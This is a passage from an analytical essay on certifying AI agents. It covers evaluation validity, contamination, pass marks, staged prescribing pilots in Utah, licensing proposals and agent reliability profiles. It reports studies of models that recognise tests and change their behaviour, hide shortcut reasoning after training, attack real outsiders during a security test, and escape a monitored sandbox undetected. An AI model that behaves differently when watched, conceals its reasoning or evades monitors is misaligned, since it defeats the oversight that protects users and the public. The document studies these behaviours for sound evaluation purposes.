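Caban and three language models each classified all 55 papers in the survey. They agreed well on which statistic a paper had used (alpha 0.83) but much less on whether the paper had misused it (0.55). Between 8% and 10% of the quotations that the language models gave as evidence did not appear in the papers. A certifier who relies on an AI grader should therefore check the grader's quotations against the original conversation.

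Experts can disagree too. In a study by Jafari and colleagues, also cited by Caban, three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of language models' responses about mental health. Their alpha was −0.203, so they agreed less than chance would predict. Their intraclass correlations were between 0.087 and 0.295. Caban concludes that researchers should define such a construct better before measuring it, rather than lower the threshold. The shop can define giving in fairly easily, with a written rule that it includes any payment, credit or voucher outside the policy. A definition may not resolve the disagreement in mental health, where clinicians can really disagree about what a safe response is. Averaging their ratings would then hide a dispute that the certificate's readers ought to know about.

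### Do the losses multiply?

Caban combines the three stages in one formula:

*V*(total) ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃

*V*₁ is how closely the tasks match an ideal set for the construct, *V*₂ is how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones, and *V*₃ is how well the graders agree with an independent standard. Each runs from 0 to 1. An evaluation that loses 30% of its validity in the tasks, 20% in the simulation and 25% in the grading retains at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42, even though no single stage loses more than 30%.

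Caban calls this a heuristic and says that it is not a proved theorem. It assumes that the losses at the three stages are independent. To see why that matters, suppose validity were simply the share of conversations that a stage leaves sound. Out of 100 conversations, 30 have a flawed task, 20 an unrealistic customer and 25 a wrong grade. The number that survive all three stages depends on how far these groups overlap:

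| Overlap between the flaws | Sound conversations |
|---|---|
| As large as possible | 70 |
| What independence would produce | 42 |
| None | 25 |

More than 42 conversations might survive, because flaws could easily overlap. A confusing scenario, for example, is likely to produce both an odd customer and a doubtful grade. Caban considers a different kind of dependence, in which models from one developer write the tasks, play the customers and grade the results. These models may share blind spots that earlier studies of mixed systems did not measure, so the three estimates would be too high. Caban maintains that the product is still an upper limit in that case, but on this simple reading the first row of the table exceeds it.

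The formula also multiplies quantities of different kinds: an overlap between sets of tasks, a correlation and an agreement coefficient. Caban did not calculate the product for any real benchmark, because the last factor was missing or undefined for every benchmark in the paper. Multiplying the agent's 98.5% refusal rate by 0.42 would not give its refusal rate in the shop. The argument is useful for a more modest point, which is that good grading can't make up for a bad scenario, so an evaluator has to check every stage and report each result separately.

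### Leaked items and training toward the test

The problems described so far can arise even if an agent has never seen the test. *Contamination* occurs when test items end up in a model's training data. Developers collect huge amounts of text from the web, and people soon copy a published test into repositories, articles and forum posts. The model may then reproduce a memorised answer without having the quality that the item is meant to measure.

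If a share *c* of the items has leaked and the model passes all of them, its score will be *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*, where *p* is its success rate on new items. With 30% of the items leaked and a *p* of 80%, the score is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80, or 86%. An evaluator can check for leaks by writing new items of the same difficulty and comparing the model's scores on the two sets. A much higher score on the old items suggests a leak, though the new items may also be harder than intended.

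A developer can also train toward a test without having any of its items. Suppose the developer learns that the test includes customers who claim to be lawyers, and trains the model to refuse anyone who mentions legal action. The model's score improves. The improvement is genuine if the model has become firmer in general, but it may still pay a customer who claims to be a journalist. The evaluator can only tell which has happened by testing the model with kinds of pressure that the developer did not expect.

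Training a model against an indicator can make the indicator unreliable. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and evaluators read this text for signs of cheating. If a developer penalises its model during training whenever the text mentions a shortcut, the model may learn to take fewer shortcuts, or it may take just as many and stop writing about them. An evaluator who counted shortcuts by reading the reasoning would see an improvement in both cases.

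Certification could encourage this kind of training, because if an agent could fail over a sentence in its reasoning, its developer would have a commercial reason to train such sentences away. A certifier that uses written reasoning as evidence should at least ask the developer whether it has trained the agent on that text, deliberately or not.

### Agents that recognise a test

Even with new items and careful graders, an agent may work out that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of cases in one test, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news article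 on the same findings, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found evaluation awareness in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the agent behaves. Suppose the refund agent pays improper refunds in 1% of conversations when it suspects a test and in 6% when it doesn't. Suppose also that it suspects a test in 90% of the evaluator's conversations but in only 5% of the shop's.

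- In the test, the rate of improper payments is 0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 6% = 1.5%.
- In the shop, it is 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 6% = 5.75%.

The evaluator would still measure 1.5%, as in the original example, but the shop would lose money almost four times as often as it expected. Running 20,000 conversations instead of 200 would only make the 1.5% more precise. If the agent paid improperly in 3% of conversations whether or not it suspected a test, both rates would be 3% and its suspicions wouldn't matter. A certifier therefore can't tell from the 96% alone how far to distrust a result, because that figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how this affected its behaviour.

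To measure whether a model's awareness of a test affects its behaviour, Anthropic has an investigator examine each transcript from its automated behaviour tests with tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge then scores how far that awareness shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026) quotes the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Awareness appeared to shape a choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic reports neither how much the behaviour changed nor in which direction, and a certifier would need to know both.

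*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did find a large change in one small experiment. Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions also said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative. If it holds more widely, how well a test works on one version of a model is a poor guide to how well it will work on the next.

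Recognising a test can also make an agent look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. In the tests, an agent working on a long task meets a warning, restriction or other obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models succeeded less often in the tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. For example, a refund agent might wrongly assume that the evaluator was testing its kindness and pay a claim it would have refused in the shop.

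Hsu and Arnesen then told models that they were in an evaluation, which made no significant difference to their results. Telling them the evaluation's correct purpose or a false one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. An agent's guess about what the evaluator wants may therefore affect its results more than its suspicion that it is being tested. This may help explain peralice's result, since the added statement disclosed both that the model was being tested and that the test was about behaviour.

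In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators against excusing a bad result because the agent thought nothing was real. They replayed AISI's July incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked real outsiders during a security test, in simulated versions of the same exercise. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

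They recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that this will sometimes be unfair to an agent that does better in real use. The stricter rule still seems preferable for certification, because a needless failure means a delay and a second round of tests for the shop, whereas the harm from a false pass falls on people who never agreed to the risk.

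Evaluators rely largely on what a model writes to tell whether it has recognised a test, but models can increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without written working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Noticing that a customer seems artificial presumably takes much less reasoning, so an agent's not mentioning a test is only weak evidence that it did not notice one.

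### Secret items, realistic settings and real customers

Keeping the test items secret, as Gray Swan does, is the obvious defence against contamination, but the secrecy weakens as the items are used. If the agent's model runs on its developer's servers, every test sends the items there, and the evaluator has to rely on a contract that forbids the developer from keeping or training on them. An evaluator with a large stock of items could use each one a limited number of times and then publish it, so that outsiders could at least inspect old items.

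Generating new items for each test avoids leaks but brings back the problem of flawed tasks. A language model that writes scenarios may produce too many of one kind, and graders could agree perfectly on all of them without noticing the imbalance. Caban suggests having experts in the field judge a sample of 100 generated tasks and reporting the share that represent the construct. The new items also need to differ in more than names and dates, because an agent that has learnt to handle a script will probably handle the same script with those details changed.

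More realistic settings make a test harder to recognise. The evaluator could base its simulated customers on the shop's past conversations, with personal details removed, and put the difficult claims among many routine ones. Using past conversations would also improve the simulated customers. But models are getting better at recognising tests, so a setting that works now may not work next year. The test should also have no real effects. The refund agent's payment system should look genuine to the agent but move no money, because the security incidents described earlier happened when models in a test had access to real systems.

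Observing the agent in use avoids the need to imitate real conditions. Once the agent is working, the shop can have staff review a random sample of its conversations and payments and compare the failure rate with the one from the test. The shop needs these records anyway to notice drift. It could also send a few scripted customers to the live agent among the real ones, as retailers do with mystery shoppers. If the agent pays improperly in 1.5% of test conversations and 5.75% of live ones, the test is flawed, even if nobody can tell whether the agent recognised it, the simulated customers were too polite or the scenarios were poorly chosen. Hsu and Arnesen's group at OpenAI has begun to track this kind of gap directly.

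The drawback is that real customers and real money are at risk while the shop finds out. Rare failures will also take a long time to appear, and the shop has to detect them when they do. Staff could not read everything, so the shop would probably use another AI system as a monitor. AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

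In one AISI experiment, models had to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but did not read their reasoning. AISI tested Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the model refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped from the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2's undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. A shop's monitor has an easier job with refunds, because each one leaves a record that staff can check against the policy, but it would have more trouble with a false statement to a customer that leaves no trace in the payment log.

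### Screening a profile before reading it

As a further safeguard, long clinical personality tests such as the MMPI-3 contain *validity scales*, which detect people who answer carelessly, exaggerate their problems or present themselves too favourably. If scores on these scales are too high, the psychologist does not interpret the rest of the profile. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts this idea to the confidence that language models express in their own answers.

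Cacioli used results from 20 models on 524 questions. After nearly every answer, the model had to keep or withdraw it, and then bet or decline to bet that it was correct. A model's confidence is informative only if it keeps right answers more often than wrong ones. Cacioli marks a model's profile as invalid if it shows any of these patterns:

| Pattern | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Keeps its wrong answers | 95% or more of them |
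| Withdraws its correct answers | 50% or more of them |
| Withdraws answers to questions on which at least 85% of models keep theirs | 50% or more of them |
| Withdraws correct answers more often than wrong ones | Any difference |

Suppose the refund agent answers 100 questions about orders and gets 80 right. When it is allowed to withdraw answers, it keeps 78 of the 80 right ones and 19 of the 20 wrong ones. Its profile is invalid because it keeps 95% of its wrong answers. If the shop passed every withdrawn answer to a member of staff, that would catch only one mistake in 20.

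Four of the 20 models had invalid profiles and two more were borderline. On 32.6% of all questions, DeepSeek-R1, one of the four, withdrew its answer and then bet that the answer was correct. No other model did this on more than 0.6%. Checking for contradictions like this takes little effort and would stop an evaluator from reporting a confidence score for a model whose withdrawals and bets conflict.

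Cacioli's main evidence for the screen is weaker than it looks, because it partly follows from how Cacioli grouped the models. The correlation between keeping an answer and being right averaged 0.18 in the 16 models that passed or were borderline, and −0.20 in the four invalid models. Cacioli presents this difference as a separate test of the screen. However, three of the four invalid models had met the screen's criterion of withdrawing correct answers more often than wrong ones, and any model that does this must have a negative correlation.

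The screen also catches only extreme patterns. Cacioli ran it on eight artificial ways of responding, and it passed one that kept 80% of answers at random, even though that pattern carries no information. Twelve of the 20 models had inconsistent profiles between judging an answer they had already given and choosing beforehand how to approach a question. An evaluator therefore can't screen a model once and assume its results on every other test are interpretable. Cacioli describes the thresholds as provisional until somebody repeats the study with other models.

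Nobody has yet built validity scales for tests of what agents do, but the shop's evaluator could use the calm conversations and the genuine claims for this purpose. An agent that fails the calm conversations may have a broken connection to the order database, and one that refuses the genuine claims may be refusing everybody. In either case, the evaluator should withhold the score for resistance to pressure until it has found the cause. These checks would not catch an agent that recognised the test and handled every claim properly while it lasted, because its results would look like a good agent's until the shop compared them with its own payment records.

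## Setting the pass mark

The certifier has to decide which scores are good enough before the agent starts work, but the shop can compare test results with its payment records only afterwards. The Mindprint has four possible decisions but no thresholds for them. Examining boards have long faced the same problem with doctors, pilots and accountants.

### How examiners choose a cut score

A *cut score* is the lowest passing score. Many boards set it with the Angoff method, which the psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of experts agrees on what a barely competent candidate can do. Each expert then estimates how likely such a candidate is to answer each item correctly. The experts usually compare and revise their estimates, and the average over all items becomes the cut score.

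For the refund job, the panel could be experienced supervisors who picture a barely acceptable clerk. Suppose they expect that clerk to refuse an improper refund 98% of the time when the customer is calm, 90% when the customer claims to be a lawyer, 85% when the customer is furious and 75% when all the pressures combine. If the test includes equal numbers of each type of customer, the cut score is the average, 87%.

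Other methods rely on judgments about people instead of test items. In the contrasting-groups method, supervisors name some workers who are competent and some who are not. Both groups take the test, and the board picks the score that best separates them. In the borderline-group method, the board tests only people whom supervisors consider borderline and uses their typical score as the pass mark.

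These methods for setting a pass mark depend on experience with people. Supervisors can picture a barely competent clerk because they have trained dozens of clerks, but nobody has a similar picture of a barely competent agent. An agent may refuse everyone who claims to be a lawyer and then pay a customer who uses one odd phrase, so estimates based on clerks could be badly wrong. The contrasting-groups method would need a set of agents with known records in this job, but developers replace their models within months. A standard for clerks may also be too lenient for software. A manager can step in after a few dozen cases to correct a clerk who gives in too often, but an agent may have handled thousands by then.

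One way around the problem is to base the pass mark on human performance. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for medical AI, had physicians write responses to 285 cases. Other physicians counted how many points of a scoring guide each response covered. The average was about ten, which became the threshold for AI systems. An average is a demanding pass mark, since many of the physicians' own responses must fall below it. The study also tested no group known to be incompetent, so the threshold reflects typical physician coverage rather than the minimum needed for safety. *ClinConsensus* warns against treating it as a universal safety threshold.

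*AgentLens* (2026) uses agents as the contrasting groups. It scores the quality of 1,815 attempts at programming tasks, of which 1,136 succeeded and 679 failed. The cut of 46.4 comes from a smaller pilot set, where it gave the highest value of Youden's *J*. This is the share of successes above the cut plus the share of failures below it, minus 1. Many successes and failures still scored between about 35 and 55, and the quality score includes whether the attempt succeeded, which makes the groups look further apart. Youden's *J* also gives equal weight to both error rates, which is rarely right for a safety decision.

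MLCommons has mostly graded AI systems against each other. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) explains that a score of 5% unsafe responses does not by itself indicate low or high risk, and that there was too little evidence to set absolute thresholds. In the next version, described in *AILuminate* (2025), a system earns "Good" if its share of unsafe responses is between half and one and a half times that of a reference system. If the reference agent paid 1.5% of improper claims, an agent that paid between 0.75% and 2.25% would be "Good", whether or not the shop could afford the losses. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit, 0.1% unsafe responses, which systems were not meeting at the time.

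For refunds, the shop can probably set a better pass mark by starting from the loss it can bear. If 200 customers a day press for an improper refund and the shop can tolerate paying two of them, the agent's true failure rate with such customers must be no more than 1%.

### Averages and minimums

The certifier also needs a rule for combining the scores in a profile. A *compensatory* rule averages the scores, so a strength can offset a weakness. A *conjunctive* rule requires a minimum score on every construct.

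*EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday digital work, combines the two. Graders rate each part of the result from 1 to 5, and the agent passes if its weighted average is at least 4.25 (85%) and no part scores below 3. *EverydayBench* also recalculated its results with other thresholds, and the minimum made little difference at the 85% cut-off. When there are few parts, an average of 4.25 leaves little room for a low score. With four equally weighted parts, for example, one can score 2 only if the other three score 5.

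Longer profiles leave more room for high scores to offset a low one. With eight constructs, an agent could score 1 for confidentiality and still average 4.25 if the other seven averaged about 4.7. It would then be certified despite routinely giving out customers' addresses. Politeness can reasonably make up for slowness, but nothing in the refund job makes up for disclosing addresses, so confidentiality needs its own minimum score. The financial profile by Hsu and colleagues uses safety floors for the same reason.

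Requiring every minimum has a cost, because each test will sometimes fail a sound agent by bad luck. If a sound agent passes each of eight independent tests 95% of the time, it passes all eight with probability

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

If an agent must pass eight independent tests, and a sound agent passes each one 95% of the time, about a third of sound agents will fail at least one. For 95% of sound agents to pass all eight, each test would have to pass a sound agent about 99.4% of the time, which means longer tests or lower minimum scores. The tests may not be fully independent. If a sound agent that fails one test by chance is more likely to fail others, then with a 95% pass rate on each test, more than 66% of sound agents will pass all eight, but never more than 95%.

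The certifier could instead allow a second attempt at any failed test. A sound agent would then pass each test 99.75% of the time and all eight 98% of the time. But an unsound agent with a 10% chance of passing a particular test would have a 19% chance with two attempts and a 65% chance with ten. A human candidate has to wait and pay for each attempt, but a developer can submit ten slightly different versions of an agent in an afternoon. The certifier should therefore limit the number of attempts and count attempts by near-identical versions toward the same limit.

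The shop can set minimums only for failures it could never accept, such as leaking personal data, and average the other scores.

### What a clean test can show about rare failures

Suppose the agent makes no errors in 300 test conversations. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the evaluator can rule out only failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. In general, after *n* independent runs without a failure, the upper limit at this confidence level is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

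If the agent handles 10,000 cases a day, a 1% failure rate means 100 failures a day. If each were a wrongful refund at the $200 limit, the shop would lose $20,000 a day, even though the agent passed every test run. The true failure rate may be far lower, but 300 runs are too few to establish that.

A rule of "no failures in 300" also treats good agents harshly:

| True failure rate | Failures a day in 10,000 cases | Chance of passing |
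|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 97% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 74% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 22% |
| 1% | 100 | 5% |

An agent with a failure rate of 0.1% has about a one in four chance of failing a test that requires 300 clean conversations. The evaluator could allow one failure and still rule out rates above 1%, but that takes about 475 conversations instead of 300. The evaluator has to fix the number of conversations in advance, because almost any agent would eventually pass if the test ran until 300 clean ones came in a row.

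To show that the agent fails no more than once a day, the evaluator would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. Simulated conversations are cheap enough to make that possible, but the runs also have to be independent. As with Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, repeating a few scripts many times would not show how the agent behaves in other situations.

The upper limit also applies only to the kind of case tested. Suppose all 300 test customers pressed for improper refunds, but only 2% of real customers do. The shop then has 200 such cases a day and should expect at most about two wrongful payments among them. The test gives no information about the other 9,800 cases.

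### False passes and false fails

A *false pass* means certifying an agent that does not meet the standard, and a *false fail* means rejecting one that does. Suppose developers submit 1,000 agents, 50 of them unsafe, and the test correctly classifies 90% of safe agents and 90% of unsafe ones.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe agents | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Safe agents | 855 | 95 | 950 |
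| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

Suppose 1,000 agents apply for certification, 950 of them safe, and the test correctly classifies 90% of the safe agents and 90% of the unsafe ones. Of the 140 agents that fail, 95 are safe, so a developer whose agent fails can reasonably ask for a closer look. Of the 860 that pass, five are unsafe. That is only about 0.6%, mostly because 95% of the applicants were safe to begin with. If half had been unsafe, the same test would have passed 50 unsafe agents and 450 safe ones, and one certificate in ten would have been wrong. To work out how trustworthy its certificates are, a certifier therefore needs to estimate what share of applicants are unsafe, as well as knowing the test's accuracy.

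Raising the cut score reduces false passes and increases false fails. The best cut depends on how much each costs. Here are three possible cuts for the same 1,000 agents, with the total cost measured in false fails:

| Cut score | False passes | False fails | Total if a false pass costs 5 times as much | 20 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 38 | 88 | 238 | 1,038 |
| Middle | 5 | 95 | 120 | 195 | 595 |
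| High | 2 | 190 | 200 | 230 | 390 |

The low cut is best when a false pass is five times as bad as a false fail, the middle cut at 20 times and the high cut at 100 times. Moving from the low cut to the middle one prevents five false passes and adds 57 false fails, so it is worthwhile if a false pass is more than 11.4 times as bad. The low cut may be right for an agent that only drafts replies, but an agent that pays refunds at 10,000 cases a day needs a higher one. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin point out that in healthcare the two errors are rarely equally serious.

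A harsh or lenient grader in effect moves the pass mark without anyone deciding to. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), language models graded essays from public collections, including some from Brazil's national school-leaving exam, the ENEM. With a pass mark of 600 points, the harshest of the cheap models wrongly failed 56% of all the ENEM essays. After an adjustment based on 100 essays with known scores, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about one essay in four still got the wrong result. On another set of essays, unadjusted models wrongly failed between 11% and 86%, compared with 4% for a trained human. The paper concludes that none of its AI graders should decide alone who passes. The analysis was exploratory, and essays are harder to grade than refunds, but an evaluator could run the same check by having the grader score conversations that people have already judged to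 be near the pass mark. Two AI graders could meet Caban's threshold for agreement between graders and still both be too lenient.

### Permission in stages

A certifier can let the agent start under close supervision and relax the supervision as evidence accumulates, instead of making one decision on test results. Utah is trying this with AI systems that prescribe medicine. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health announced a one-year pilot in which its app issues first prescriptions for acne treatments. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the app examines photographs of the patient's face, asks about medical history and calculates a severity score. It prescribes only treatments applied to the skin, for mild or moderate acne, and refers severe cases to a doctor.

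*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review, similar to those in an earlier pilot that began in January and lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the plan for the earlier pilot. The last two rows use the rule of three.

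| | Acne prescriptions (Nolla) | Renewals (Doctronic) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approves each prescription first | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Physician reviews each one afterwards | Up to the 500th | Next 1,000 |
| Physician checks a sample | Weekly | 5–10% each month |
| Upper limit if the first stage finds no errors | 3% | 1.2% |
| Upper limit if neither of the first two stages finds any | 0.6% | 0.24% |

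Even if the first 100 acne prescriptions are all correct, the AI could be wrong in up to 3% of cases when it begins to prescribe without approval. That may be acceptable for a cream, where a mistake is usually mild and reversible. The same error rate would be hard to defend for a heart drug, and Doctronic's list includes several heart drugs.

Staged permission has two advantages over a test. The patients are real, which avoids the problems of artificial customers, and a physician can stop early mistakes before they do harm. But each stage still needs a pass mark. The draft agreement with Doctronic lists what the company will measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no required level for these measures. The thresholds for moving to the next stage are numbers of patients. The state can end the agreement at any time, so a bad result could still stop the pilot, but nobody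 has defined a bad result in advance.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Whether 91% is good enough to pass depends on how serious the disagreements in the other 9% are, since some may be matters of taste and others dangerous. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". However, the physicians work for Doctronic and the sample is small. The state has started an independent review.

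Opinions of the pilots differ. The law professor Michelle Mello counts the staged review among the Utah pilot's meaningful safeguards (Stanford Health Policy, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*). The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

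How serious that objection is depends on the sample size. If a physician checks 50 prescriptions a week and 1% are wrong, the chance of finding no errors is about 61% in one week and 13% over four. Sampling would probably reveal a steady problem within a month, but by then many patients would have received a wrong prescription. The shop could use the same stages for refunds, with staff confirming the first 300 payments. It should also write down how many errors would stop the agent from advancing and how many would send it back a stage.

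### Licensing AI as a clinician

Utah's permission is legally a waiver. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that the acne pilot is not an endorsement and forbids Nolla from advertising it as one. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said that with the renewal pilot the state had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human.

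Bressman would prefer an actual licence, and *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposes one modelled on the licensing of doctors. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the AI would take a national examination and then work under supervision in accredited health systems, as a doctor does in residency. The licence would specify what the AI may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. The AI would retake updated tests every year, and a board could suspend the licence or put the AI on probation.

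*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, follows the same order but adds a pass mark. Bergman told Penn LDI that the AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then see a set number of patients under supervision before receiving a licence for one or two years. An AI in a rural clinic might take histories and suggest next steps but not prescribe without a clinician.

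The median is a clear standard, and stricter than the one for people, since most human candidates who score below it still pass. It may still be too easy for AI, because exams for doctors don't test abilities that almost every human candidate has, such as noticing that a question makes no sense. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin cite research by Griot and colleagues in which medical language models did well on exams but often failed to recognise that none of the options was correct. The supervised period would therefore have to provide most of the evidence, but the proposed standard for it is only "adequate performance", without a figure.

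Others want fewer barriers. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the US Congress, would let AI prescribe without human approval. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) would require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what a medical AI may do. This would make it hard to impose a false fail, but also to correct a false pass, which is sensible only if false passes do little harm. Bressman has the opposite concern about Utah and says states should set clear standards rather than let developers choose the terms.

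The licensing proposals also differ on what should be licensed. According to CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, Bressman and colleagues would give the developer a licence for the base model and let hospitals decide how to use it locally. Bergman and colleagues would license an AI for a defined role in a particular setting, and Bergman argues that clinical risk arises where the system is used rather than in the model. A licence for the refund agent's base model would not cover the shop's instructions, its payment tool or the $200 limit, all of which affect how much money a persuasive customer can get.

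## What a certificate covers and when it lapses

A certifier can certify a model, a product built on that model, or one deployment of the product. Testing the model is cheapest overall because every company that rents it can share the cost. But a certificate for the model, like a licence for it, would not cover the instructions, tools and limits that each company adds.

MLCommons rates products on its Agentic Product Maturity Ladder, a prototype from December 2025. A product moves up the ladder by meeting reliability thresholds on one specific task for a series of principles, such as staying within set boundaries. A shop could use the ratings to choose between two refund products, but once it connects the one it chooses to its own payment system, it is running a set-up that MLCommons has not tested.

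The Agent Reliability Profile, a September 2026 working draft by Hsu and colleagues, covers a deployment rather than a product. They wrote it for financial firms but expect the approach to work elsewhere once experts in each field have described the operating conditions. A good test result for the product can serve as evidence in a profile but can't replace one. Requiring a profile for each deployment seems right for an agent that pays out money, although each shop then has to pay for its own testing.

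### The claim in an Agent Reliability Profile

Each profile makes one claim, that a deployment *D* works reliably within stated limits:

*S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*)

The full profile adds the support for that claim and the conditions on it:

*P*(*D*) = {*S*(*D*), *E*, *F*, *V*, *I*}

A profile of the refund agent might contain the following.

| Part | Meaning | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
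| *T* | Autonomy tier | T3: handles a claim alone and asks staff when unsure |
| *O* | Operating domain | Refund claims on the shop's own orders, in English, by text |
| *A*⁺ | Permitted actions | Read orders, write case notes, message customers, pay refunds of up to $200 per order |
| *A*⁻ | Prohibited actions | Make any other payment, change order records, widen its own permissions, create other agents |
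| *C* | Controls | A cap in the payment system, read-only access to orders, a log of every action, a staffed queue for handovers |
| *E* | Evidence | Three improper payments in 200 test conversations, with the source of every entry |
| *F* | Floors | No payment above the cap, no disclosure of another customer's data |
| *V* | Validity | One month, or until a listed change |
| *I* | Issuer and identity | The issuer, the accountable owner, the version of the test, signatures |

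The tiers run from T0, where the software only makes suggestions, to T4, where it acts without approval and other software blocks anything outside its limits. At T2 a person approves every material action. The tier depends on how the shop actually uses the agent, so if it reports T2 but its logs show staff approving every payment within seconds, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as T3. They suggest testing the reviewers with deliberately wrong proposals, which the system intercepts before they do harm. A T3 agent that asks staff for help likewise has no fallback at night if nobody is on duty.

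Hsu and colleagues sort actions into 12 classes, largely by how hard they are to undo. They group refunds with other movements of money, which they treat as irreversible. They also list 55 possible controls but leave the choice to the deploying firm. The tests check whether the chosen controls exist. If the shop's policy gives the agent read-only access but the agent's password allows changes, the profile has to show the conflict.

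### Asserted, validated, verified

The same claim can have three levels of assurance:

1. For an *asserted* profile, the shop compiles its own documents and settings, and nobody runs the agent.
2. For a *validated* profile, the shop tests the agent in its own environment.
3. For a *verified* profile, a qualified independent assessor runs those tests.

Autonomy, domain, actions and controls each get a level, and the profile's overall level is the lowest of the four. If an assessor verifies the refund agent's actions and controls but the shop only asserts the agent's autonomy tier, the profile is Level 1.

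Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 changes only who runs the tests. The levels don't measure how hard the tests are, so a test with only polite customers would be just as inadequate at Level 3.

A *benchmarked* profile is separate from the levels. An independent assessor runs the agent in a shared environment with hidden scenarios that change over time, so results from different firms can be compared. Because the shared environment is less like the shop's own, a benchmark result doesn't raise the level. A shop choosing between products would want the benchmark, while an insurer covering the shop's losses would find a verified profile more useful.

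Hsu and colleagues have published worked examples but no profiles of real deployments. The first step in their programme is to find out whether two institutions would describe the same deployment in the same words.

### Where psychometric scores fit

The Agent Reliability Profile covers operational reliability rather than personality, but it overlaps with much of the Mindprint. Hsu and colleagues ask for measurements of confidence accuracy, consistency across equivalent inputs, tool discipline and rule compliance, which are close to the Mindprint's calibration, context stability and tool integrity. Their example for a financial-crime agent sets a minimum standard for avoiding invented facts, which is part of source integrity. Their validity conditions serve much the same purpose as the Validity Passport.

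A psychometric test could show more precisely why an agent fails. Hsu and colleagues want scenarios with hostile inputs and attempts to induce prohibited actions. Counting failures in these scenarios doesn't distinguish an agent that gives in to people who claim to be lawyers from one that misreads the policy, but a test that varies one kind of pressure at a time does. Psychometric scores could also cover tone and even-handedness, whereas Hsu and colleagues leave fairness to other frameworks.

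The scores would be most useful if they predicted conduct outside the tested conditions. For example, if the shop wants to raise the refund limit to $500, its reliability evidence from a $200 limit may no longer apply, but a valid score for resistance to pressure might indicate whether to expect trouble. Nobody has yet shown that such scores predict this for agents. For now, a certifier could record the scores as evidence under *E* and set floors for the critical ones under *F*, but should avoid counting the same 200 conversations twice under different names.

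### Certifying autonomy alone

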